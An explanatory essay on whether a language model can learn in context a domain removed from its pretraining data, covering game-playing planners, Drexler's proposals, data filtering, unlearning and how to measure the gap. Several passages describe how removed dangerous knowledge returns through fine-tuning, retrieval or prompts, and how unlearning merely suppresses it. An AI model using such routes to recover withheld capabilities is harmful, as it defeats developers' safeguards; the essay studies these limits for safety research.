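# Can a model learn in context what was left out of its training data?

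## The claim that training data limits what a planner can do

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer first trains it to predict a very large body of writing. This main training stage, called pretraining, sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network outputs for a given input. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but new material can still affect each answer through the context, which is everything the model processes at that moment. The context can include the user's instructions, examples, documents, results from software tools, and text the model has already produced.

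Developers can leave a subject out of the pretraining data, for instance because it would help someone build a weapon. Whether the omission limits the finished model depends on how much of that subject the model can learn from context. This is important for planning, where a system has to work out what its actions would lead to. One argument is that a system cannot plan in a domain that is missing from its training data. The reasoning is easiest to follow in programs that play board games, because the parts of a planner are clearly separate in them.

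### Search and world models in AlphaZero and MuZero

A planner is a system that chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. Its world model is whatever it uses to make those predictions, and search is the procedure it uses to go through possible actions and their consequences. When a chess player thinks "if I take the pawn, I lose the bishop", their knowledge of chess is the world model, and working through the moves is the search.

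*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out a series of simulated games from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that it has rarely tried, that a neural network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions so far. The network takes a position *s* and returns (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*), where **p** gives a probability for each move and *v* estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network learned both from games that AlphaZero played against itself. After each game, training moved *v* towards the actual result and **p** towards the moves that the search had preferred.

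AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, so it didn't have to learn them and its search had an exact simulator of each game. They used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except for a noise term scaled to the typical number of legal moves. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, then champion programs in chess and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach to such games can be both general and strong. However, only the method was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game from random weights, so nothing the chess instance learned carried over to shogi.

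Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans without being given the rules. MuZero learns three functions from play. The first turns what the program has observed into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and predicts move probabilities and an expected result, much as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero then runs nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero, but over internal states instead of real positions. These states need not reproduce the board, because MuZero is trained only to predict the quantities that planning uses. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

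Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much extra search helped. In Go, they let the trained programs search for up to ten seconds a move. MuZero had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second, but it kept pace with AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator. In Atari, more search helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, "perhaps because of greater model inaccuracy". This explanation is a guess that they did not test separately. If it is right, the same search procedure helps more when the world model is better, which is the intuition behind the argument about training data.

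### The argument and its unstated premise

Set out in steps, and applied to planners in general, the argument runs:

1. The search method is general. It works in any domain for which the planner has a world model.
2. The world model therefore sets the planner's reach, meaning the set of domains in which it can choose actions competently.
3. The planner learns its world model from training data.
4. So leaving a domain out of the training data leaves it out of the planner's reach.

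The game programs are decent evidence that search is general, at least across board games with clear rules and, with MuZero, across video games. They fit less well with the inference from a planner's world model to what it can reach. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess before its first training game, yet it began by playing at random. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, in which it learned to judge which moves deserve attention and which positions are good. MuZero did well at Atari even when it chose moves directly from its network with almost no search, so training had built some of the benefit of looking ahead into its weights.

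This step in the argument can be defended if "world model" is taken broadly, because an estimate that a position is winning also predicts what an action will lead to, only further ahead. But then the rules of a domain are only part of its world model, and perhaps the smaller part. A planner given the rules of an unfamiliar game still lacks the judgement that AlphaZero needed millions of positions to form.

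The larger gap is between the premise that a planner learns its world model from training data and the conclusion that anything left out of that data is out of reach. The premise doesn't rule out other sources. The conclusion follows only if planners learn world models *only* during training, and people usually leave out that second "only" when they make the argument.

The addition is harmless for a program like MuZero. After training, a MuZero instance for Go is given only Go boards, so nobody would expect it to learn shogi. AlphaZero is a partial exception, because its knowledge of how the pieces move came from its programmers and not from data. They supplied it as exact code before training began, so the comparison with a language model reading a rulebook is loose. But it shows that the parts of a world model can come from different sources, and for a language model the obvious other source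 is context.

### How context could supply what training left out

In-context learning changes what a model can do through its context, without changing its weights. The first prominent demonstration was with OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests of GPT-3 with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit in the context window, the limit on how much text the model can read at once ("few-shot", typically 10 to 100 examples). On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, the gain from few-shot examples over zero-shot grew with model size. On some tasks, the examples helped little even for the largest model.

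Textbooks describe this result in two different ways. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that the model learns during inference, when the finished model is run, from the "newly added experience" in the prompt. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as wording the input so that a model performs a desired task. The second description would fit a model that learns nothing new and only selects the existing ability that the user wants. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of roughly that kind, in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. If selection is all that happens, a model cannot use context to learn a domain that pretraining left out.

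GPT-3's results don't show which description is right. Its developers pretrained it on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) without removing question answering, translation, or anything else the tests required. Its gain of three and a half points on CoQA may well have come from seeing the expected form of an answer. Testing the hidden premise requires a model whose training data lacked the domain.

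A model could get material missing from its training data in several ways, the simplest being for a user to type it into the prompt. A description of a game's rules specifies which state each action leads to, and worked examples let the model infer unstated regularities.

In a retrieval system, software searches a collection of documents or the web and places the passages it finds in the model's context, so the user does not need to know more about the subject than the model does.

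A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a simulated environment, and its output comes back to the model as text. With a live environment, the model can try an action, read what happened and adjust its next attempt. MuZero gathered its experience in much the same way, except that its weights changed as a result and a deployed language model's weights do not. A tool may also make the predictions itself. A language model that can run a chess simulator does not need to hold the rules of chess in its weights or its context, which puts it in a position close to AlphaZero's.

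The model's own earlier output also belongs on the list. A model can write out deductions from what it has just read and what it learned in pretraining, which adds conclusions to its context that no document contained.

If a model with no pretraining data from a domain could use any of these to choose actions competently there, the hidden premise would be false. None is sure to work. The material has to exist and fit in the context window, and the model needs enough background to understand it. The model must then turn a description into predictions about particular actions, and compare many such predictions without losing track. Anything it learns this way is also lost when the context is cleared, unless the surrounding software stores it.

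### Who relies on the argument

The closest early form of this claim is in Eric Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), which proposes a way to use superintelligent problem-solvers before anyone knows how to control a superintelligent agent. The proposal separates the capacity to learn from what has been learned. A capable AI system would first produce the most compact system (MDL stands for "minimum description length") that can still learn in an open-ended way. This system would omit vocabulary, history and most of biology, since they take up space and are easy to teach again later. Developers would then teach copies of it one speciality each, from material they had audited.

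Drexler applied the idea directly to plans. He reasoned that a specific plan aimed at the outside world must contain a lot of particular information about that world, and that a system stripped down to its learning ability has no use for such information and so will tend to lack it. This is close to the claim that a model can't handle a domain left out of its training data.

Drexler also wrote that once a body of information is missing, "suitable constraints on information inputs" can keep the system from acquiring it later. He therefore proposed limiting what the system reads and restarting it from a saved state, so that nothing it learns in one task carries over to the next. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised the approach as controlling both the input and the retention of specialised knowledge. Drexler's own example shows why these controls are needed. Infants start with no vocabulary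 and learn whichever language they hear, and one would expect a strong learner that starts without content to learn from what people show it in the same way.

The same condition reappears in Drexler's longer and better-known work, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which says that a system's competence is limited by information absent from its inputs "in both training and use". He allows that inference can blur this boundary a little, though nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that includes no language. Drexler also argues that discussions of advanced AI wrongly conflate learning with competence. Developers can freeze a trained system and release it as fixed software that performs without learning anything further. Read alone, that passage sounds like the hidden premise, but the limit Drexler states also takes into account information the system receives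 during use.

The bound is hard to dispute in this form. A language model cannot use information that is missing from its weights and context and that it cannot infer from them. But if a developer restricts the training data and then connects the model to a search engine, the bound does not rule out the model using the omitted information, because a search can add it to the context.

Drexler also saw task-specific training, not just ignorance, as a safeguard. He pointed out that a machine translation system needs knowledge of indefinite breadth but still only translates, because its developers trained it for that task. He expected a system to reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as guiding a vehicle. This part of his argument has held up less well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years later (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", his name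 for the overall picture), objects that he neglected foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. It interprets him as suggesting that a new model would be trained from scratch for every task in the economy. When many services run on one general model, the narrowness of a service is a poor guide to what the model could do with the right context.

The other place to look for this claim is in proposals to filter dangerous subjects out of pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. They hypothesised that a model which never learned the unsafe material would be much harder to turn to harmful ends. Their main result is that the filtered models withstood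 up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, a form of tampering available to people who hold a copy of the weights. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and did not measure planning. They also reject the premise that a model cannot learn in context what was left out of its training data. They found that filtered models can still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool provides it, and they recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several.

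*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that unlearning, the practice of altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a subject, does not stop the removed knowledge from returning through the context. The paper coins the term "ununlearning" for this return. The objection also applies to exact unlearning, which aims to produce the model that training without the data would have produced, and therefore to models trained on filtered data.

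None of these works argues that leaving material out of the training data is enough by itself to limit what a planner can do. Drexler adds controls on what the system may read and keep, and the filtering researchers concede that a model can use excluded information supplied in context. The argument loses these conditions when someone infers from a list of excluded documents that a deployed model with a browser and a long context window cannot act in the excluded domain.

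### A strict bound and a weak one

That inference can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, no context will make the restricted model competent in the omitted domain. On the weak reading, some context will, but the model will need more effort or reach a lower level of competence than if the domain had been in its training data. The extra effort might include processing more text, calling tools, making failed attempts, or having someone assemble the material.

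A single success would refute the strict bound if the training data really lacked the domain and the model planned in it instead of repeating what it had just read. The finding of O'Brien and colleagues is already evidence against the strict bound for factual questions. But AlphaZero's first games, played with a full set of rules, suggest that planning requires more, and success with facts does not necessarily carry over to it.

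The weak bound is harder to refute, but it is uninformative until someone quantifies it. If a restricted model can match one trained on the domain after reading a few pages of text, the limit is negligible. The limit is substantial if the model needs thousands of trial runs and still plays like a beginner, even though the domain was never strictly impossible to learn.

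## Setting up a fair test: what the model lacks and what the context adds

Measuring the weak bound requires two models that differ only in their pretraining data. The restricted model's data leaves out a chosen domain. The other model has the same design and training compute, but its data includes the domain. Both models take the same test twice, first closed-book, with nothing about the domain in the context, and then open-book, with the same documents, rules or examples supplied to both.

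### Four scores and two measures

Two measures condense the four scores. Their names and formulas are new here, so published studies do not report them, but anyone who has all four scores can work them out. The substitution ratio, S, is the share of the closed-book gap between the two models that context closes for the restricted model:

S = (restricted open − restricted closed) / (twin closed − restricted closed)

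The remaining gap, G, is the distance between the two models when both have the material:

G = twin open − restricted open

Suppose two models take a test marked out of 100, with these invented results:

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 10 | 40 |
| Twin | 60 | 80 |

Here S = (40 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.6, and G = 80 − 40 = 40 points. Someone who looked only at S would conclude that context did more than half the work of pretraining. But the twin had the same pages and gained 20 points from them, so the restricted model is still 40 points behind, when it started 50 behind. The two measures are connected by

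G = (1 − S) × (twin closed − restricted closed) + (twin open − twin closed)

which in this case is 0.4 × 50 + 20 = 40. The first term is the part of the original gap that context failed to close, and the second is what the twin gained from the same context. Background knowledge usually helps a reader get more out of a text, so the second term can be large.

S can also exceed 1. Suppose the closed-book scores stay the same, but the context now contains the answers to the test questions, and the restricted model scores 90 and the twin 92. S is then 80 / 50 = 1.6. Taken literally, context has replaced 160% of what pretraining taught, which makes no sense as a measure of learning. This happens because the restricted model only has to find the answers in the context, so it can score higher than the twin did when it had to recall them.

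G is more informative in such a case, because it compares two models that both had the page. A gap of 2 points means that pretraining on the domain adds almost nothing when the task is to look something up. If the gap had stayed at 30 points with the answers on the page, that would probably mean the restricted model couldn't follow the domain's vocabulary well enough to find them. A small G doesn't show that the restricted model learned the domain, since both models may have copied the answers. Evidence of learning has to come from questions that require something the context doesn't state outright.

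The restricted model's closed-book score needs measuring too, because a model with no knowledge of a subject often scores above chance. On WMDP-Bio, a four-option biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues, who used this test, therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found the same problem in a test with no options to compare. They gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth that quarter was above or below 2%. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so blind guessing gives 0.5. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.64 on quarters from 2000 to 2024, and 0.60 on those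 after 2011, which it could not have known about. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to associations with particular dates and eras.

The baseline changes the result a good deal. If a restricted model scores 40 closed-book by guessing well and 50 open-book, and its twin scores 60 closed-book, then S is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A researcher who assumed the restricted model's closed-book score was 25 would get 25 / 35, or about 0.71, and would attribute to the context points that the model earned by guessing.

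Some apparent learning may also be the model picking up the expected answer format, as probably happened with GPT-3 on CoQA. Both conditions should therefore include the same instructions and a few worked examples of the format. In the closed-book condition, these examples should come from another domain. Whoever prepares the open-book material should also finish it before seeing the test, or they may work out part of the answers for the model.

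S is unstable when the twin barely beats the restricted model closed-book, because a difference of two or three points in the denominator can double or halve it. S also depends on the context provided. An S of 0.6 after two pages of text is a very different finding from an S of 0.6 after a whole textbook and a hundred practice attempts, so a study of the weak bound should report how S changes as the context grows. If the question is about planning, the score has to measure the results of the actions a model chose, such as games won against a fixed opponent, because answering questions about the game doesn't show whether the model can plan.

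### What a restricted model may lack

Leaving a domain out of the training data can remove several kinds of content, and there's no reason to expect context to replace them all equally well. In medicine, these include facts, such as the usual dose of a drug; concepts, such as infection; rules, such as not giving a patient blood of an incompatible type; and procedures with steps in a fixed order, such as inserting a catheter. They also include practised skills, such as reading an X-ray quickly and correctly, which doctors build up over thousands of cases. Doctors also learn how a patient's body responds to what they do, such as what usually happens to blood pressure after an increase in dose and how long it takes.

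In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) collected answers from models trained without medical text that show the difference between a missing fact and a missing concept. They asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning by a bacterial toxin. A model trained without documents classed as medical correctly named contaminated food as the source but gave the wrong organisms. A model that was not trained to predict individual medical words answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute. One sentence of context might correct the first answer. The second model seems not to recognize botulism as a disease at all, and it would need much more context before a sentence about toxins could help. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models took "a cold" to mean low temperature.

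Rules and procedures seem well suited to being taught in context, because people already write them down to teach them. Practised skill is less suited to it. AlphaZero didn't get its judgement of positions from the rules of chess, and reading a textbook's description of that kind of judgement may not be enough to acquire it. Knowledge of how a domain responds to actions falls in between. A document can record typical responses, but in an unusual case the model may have to act and see what happens.

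A restricted model can also retain more ability than its developers expect. Rathi and Radford point out that their filter removes text containing medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that builds medical ability. For example, a model could learn from pages about car repair how to narrow down the cause of a fault, then apply the same reasoning to symptoms once the context supplies the medical facts. Context would then look like a powerful substitute for training, even though the training data had supplied the harder part, the reasoning.

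### Pretended ignorance and unlearning

The easiest way to simulate a model that lacks a domain is to tell an ordinary model to act as if it knew nothing about that domain. Forecasting researchers have tried this to find out what a model would have predicted before an event. *ExAnte* (2025) reports how often models relied on information from after the date they were supposed to answer from. On one set of questions, explicit instructions reduced such leaks considerably for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Gemini Pro still leaked in about 90% of its answers under most conditions.

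Newer models still have this weakness. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) compares two instructions that mean the same thing, "Assume today is May 1, 2009" and "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". The second led to far fewer leaks, and putting the date before the question worked better than putting it after. If the knowledge were absent, the wording would make no difference. The score of a model instructed this way measures how well it withholds what it knows, so it can't be used as the closed-book score of a restricted model.

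Unlearning goes further by changing the weights. It's attractive for experiments because the original model serves as the comparison, so nobody has to pretrain anything. But it may suppress knowledge without removing it, and a closed-book test can't reveal the difference.

Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had gone through RMU, a well-known unlearning method. RMU trains a finished model so that its internal activity on unwanted text resembles random noise, while its activity on other text stays much the same. The RMU model's prediction error on medical text was about three times as high as that of a model that had never learned to predict medical words. Then they trained both models on medical articles. The RMU model's error fell steeply within a few steps, and at the largest size it matched an unfiltered model after training on a thirteenth as much text as the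 most thoroughly filtered model needed. The most likely explanation is that RMU had left most of the medical knowledge in the model.

A few relevant pages in the context might bring suppressed knowledge back in the same way, which would make S too high. S can also come out too low, because some unlearning methods damage the model's use of relevant passages as well as its recall. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. They also found that its effect on closed-book scores quickly wore off when they trained the model further on unrelated Wikipedia articles, whereas the scores of their filtered models did not recover. Further training on unrelated text is therefore a useful check on any model that is supposed to lack knowledge of a domain. If its closed-book score jumps, the knowledge was probably still there.

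### New events and invented domains

A model can't have read about events that took place after its training data ends, so every released model can serve as a restricted model for later events. Testing on these events requires no special training run, and the material is real. It is harder to find a twin that differs only in having seen that material. The developer's next model will have seen it, but usually also differs in size, design and training method.

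Chronologically consistent models partly solve this. They are families of models that have the same design, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. Arunkumar and colleagues used one such family, ChronoGPT, with about 1.55 billion parameters and a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. The 2011 and 2024 versions make a reasonable pair for testing anything that happened between those dates, although the 2024 version was also trained on more text in total, so some of its advantage may come from being a better model overall.

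Stated training cutoffs need checking. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Those documents stopped in November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Anyone who chose OLMo-2 as the unrestricted twin for a test on Federal Reserve material from 2023 would have had two models that lacked the material. The researchers could check this because OLMo-2's training data is open and indexed, unlike that of most models. The usual alternative is to guess from a model's word probabilities whether it has seen a text. In their tests, this method sorted documents by period and type but did not reliably show which ones the model had seen.

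The bigger problem with testing on recent events is that they rarely belong to a new domain. A model trained on text about forty years of interest-rate decisions lacks only the facts of the latest one. Its training data already covered the concepts and how the economy tends to respond, so it can do well open-book after learning only a few new numbers.

Inventing the domain gives the researcher more control. They can write the rules of a new game or the grammar of a made-up language, choose exactly which facts and rules to include, and be sure that no model has read them. But people build new games from parts of old ones. If an invented card game has tricks and trumps, a model that knows bridge already has most of the concepts and quite possibly some of the skill. Renaming the pieces does little to fix this, so the researcher has to change the structure enough that habits from familiar games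 lead to bad moves.

No pretraining data contains an invented domain, so there is no model that learned the domain in pretraining to compare against. Researchers can train a copy of the model on generated documents or games, but that training comes at the end and covers a narrow subject, so it may not teach the domain as well as ordinary pretraining would. Without some such comparison model, researchers can show that context helped, but not how much of the benefit of training it provided.

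### Historical cutoffs

Moving the training cutoff back a century removes whole fields from the data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Such a model lacks the facts, the vocabulary and most of the concepts of computing and antibiotics, so it comes much closer to missing a whole domain than a model that lacks only last month's news.

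It is hard to keep text written after a model's cutoff date out of its training data. Luo and colleagues report that talkie, a model with a cutoff of 1930, correctly names the US president of 1936. Scans of old books carry modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes, so the researchers wrote rules to strip these from their own corpus. They also built their own tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, so that modern vocabulary wouldn't enter through it.

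The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions can also leak modern knowledge, because developers usually take the example answers from modern writers or models. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words appeared in a source passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". However, Claude Opus wrote the instructions for their first thousand examples, and people then checked them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar screen for a cutoff at the end of 1999. The screen rejects subjects that became important only after that date, even if they existed earlier, because their prominence would itself be information from the future.

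A historical model is also weaker in general. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from scanned library books, making about two and a half passes through the text. It scored 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, against 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters. Part of that gap comes from not knowing the science since 1913, but part is likely due to unfamiliarity with modern phrasing, or to less and noisier training text. An open-book failure would be just as ambiguous, because a model that can't use a programming manual might be unable to learn from it or might not understand the ordinary modern English it is written in.

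A twin model with matched compute deals with some of this. The 1930 talkie model has a released twin with the same architecture and training compute, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. But the twin's training data covers everything that came after 1930, so comparing the two can't show the effect of leaving out one particular domain.

### Filtering whole documents, and how GPT-2 picked up French

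Filtering one domain out of an otherwise modern corpus comes closest to what developers would do in practice, and it allows a matched unfiltered model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models and an unfiltered one with the same architecture on the same number of tokens. Each model must be pretrained from scratch, which takes so much compute that most experiments are limited to models far smaller than the leading ones.

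Removing whole documents about a subject leaves much of it in the training data, because it is scattered through documents about something else. Rathi and Radford examined this in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical. But only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. So at least 19% of the documents would remain after document filtering even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, because only about half of the tokens in the documents it removed were medical.

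Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, as a reminder of what a model can do with such leftovers. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues deliberately removed non-English web pages from the model's training data. They then tested it on translation by giving it a few pairs of English and French sentences in the context, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, though the best such system had reached 33.5.

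The result surprised them, so they ran a language detector over the training data and found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. Earlier systems of that kind had typically used about 500 times as much French. The remaining French included quotations in English articles, often with a translation next to them, such as a politician's remark followed by "which translates as".

A few sentence pairs in a prompt can't contain the French vocabulary needed for a whole test set, so GPT-2 must have learned most of its French in pretraining and used the context to identify the task. If Radford and colleagues had trusted their filter, they could have reported that a model with no French had learned some from a few examples. Any high S from a filtered model is open to the same doubt until someone has searched the remaining data for fragments of what was filtered out.

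### Filtering individual tokens: Rathi and Radford's study of medicine

Filtering tokens is the obvious way to remove scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to be as bad as possible at medicine and as good as before at everything else, including biology.

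The researchers first had to mark the medical tokens. For a sample of documents, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can label, such as "references to health and medical information". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one medical feature. They used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute, then ran it over the whole corpus.

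There are two ways to use the classifier's output. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens during training but never adjusts its weights to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. Rathi and Radford pretrained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method, with document filtering, and with no filtering.

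Their main measure is compute slowdown. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical articles, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that estimate. For the largest models, it was over 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. It grew with model size under both kinds of filtering.

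The 7,000-fold slowdown is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Compute for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of parameter count, so the 61-million-parameter model used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest one. The estimate therefore probably comes from extrapolating the curve below the smallest model. The large difference between token and document filtering doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

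Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, and the filtered models scored near chance. Scores in other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. Near-chance scores can't show how much the filtered models differ, because a model can't do much worse than guessing. When they asked common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the written answers, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Document filtering lowered accuracy much less.

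Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training, so removing a domain from only the later stages is not enough to build a restricted model. The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered ones, although they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model that can identify a subject it wasn't trained on could in principle learn to look things up. Rathi and Radford instead trained theirs to refuse medical questions, and the models trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model.

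Token filtering leaves related knowledge in the training data, partly by design. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excluded public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy, and any biochemistry or genetics without a medical use, so all of these stayed in, as did biology. This gives the model a good deal to build on when it reads a medical text. The setup is realistic, because a developer who removes a dangerous subject will want to keep useful related ones. But the result for medicine doesn't carry over to a domain with no related subjects left in the training data.

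All of these tests were closed-book, so they supply only two of the four scores, which is not enough to calculate S or G. Rathi and Radford worry that larger models might learn a filtered ability from the few samples that slip through, or from a few examples in the context, which a search tool could provide. They think filtering would still be worthwhile in that case, because a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject in writing gives monitoring systems more to detect.

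The worry is reasonable because filtering left a wider closed-book gap at each larger model size, but GPT-3's gains from examples in its context also grew with size. Medical test results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models are therefore weak evidence of whether a model a hundred times larger could close that gap by reading.

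## Predicting what context can add from how in-context learning works

Researchers don't yet have all four scores for a large restricted model. Until they do, theories of how models process prompts are one guide to how much such a model could learn by reading. There are two main accounts. On the selection account, examples only help the model identify a task it learned in pretraining. On the learning account, pretraining gives the model a general method of learning that it can apply to new tasks.

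### Selecting a task seen in training

Xie and colleagues formalized the selection account. In their theory, each pretraining document has a hidden concept that determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name, and an occupation follows the nationality. A model that predicts such text well must infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

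For a finite list of concepts, the theory gives

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over every concept in the pretraining data. Each concept makes its own prediction, weighted by its posterior, which is the probability of that concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

The last factor is the prior, roughly how common the concept was in pretraining.

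Suppose concept A has a prior of 99% and concept B has a prior of 1%, and each example in a prompt is ten times as probable under B as under A. Three examples multiply the odds of B by 1,000, which raises its posterior from 1% to about 91%. A fourth raises it to about 99%. But if B's prior is 0, its posterior stays at 0 however many examples the prompt contains, and A keeps all the weight even though it explains the examples badly.

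Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples, such a model's top prediction becomes the best possible one. This isn't obvious, because prompts join examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than these unnatural transitions obscure. It also assumes that the prompt's concept is in the pretraining data, so it doesn't cover new concepts.

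The zero-prior argument is valid, but how much it rules out depends on what counts as a concept. A model trained on data that leaves out chess has no concept of chess, but it has probably read many documents that state rules and then apply them, such as card-game manuals and tax guides. "Apply the rules given above" may therefore be a concept with plenty of prior weight.

Real language models also depart from exact Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's prediction to stay the same on average as it reads further data drawn from its own predictions.

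### Random labels as evidence for selection

Early experiments favoured the selection account. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 worked examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, with random labels in place of the correct ones. If the models had been learning the task from the examples, their scores should have fallen sharply. But across six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, tested on up to 26 datasets, scores mostly fell by no more than 5 points.

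Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups tested, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have shown the models what kind of text and answers to expect, while the ability to judge a review came from pretraining. Min and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't learned new tasks, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. They warned that in-context learning may not work when pretraining hasn't already taught the model that link.

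Labels mattered more in some cases than the averages suggest. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points, and later work found that reversing every label substantially hurts performance. The tasks were also familiar. A model that can already judge reviews has little need for the labels, so its doing well with random ones doesn't show that it couldn't learn from correct ones if it had to.

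### Made-up labels as evidence for learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate two abilities they called task recognition and task learning. They tested models on 16 classification datasets with correct labels and with random labels. With random labels, only task recognition can help. In a third setting, they gave no instructions and used arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels, so "positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. To answer correctly, a model then has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which class.

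Even models of 350 million parameters scored above chance with random labels, but larger models and more examples hardly raised the scores. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, and scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters, did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Min and colleagues had run most of their tests on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which may be why they saw so little learning.

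These models learned fairly little from the examples. They learned that 1 stood for a positive review, but still relied on pretraining to tell a positive review from a negative one. Gains were also flatter on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their "task learning" might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the prompt back to a concept from pretraining.

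Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

A network may learn a new task by running a learning algorithm while it processes the prompt. Pan and colleagues cite theories in which a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, in effect performs gradient descent on a small model held in its temporary internal activity. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in ordinary training. A network that did this wouldn't need to have been trained on a task before, because it wouldn't be choosing from the tasks it learned in training.

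### A worked example with straight lines

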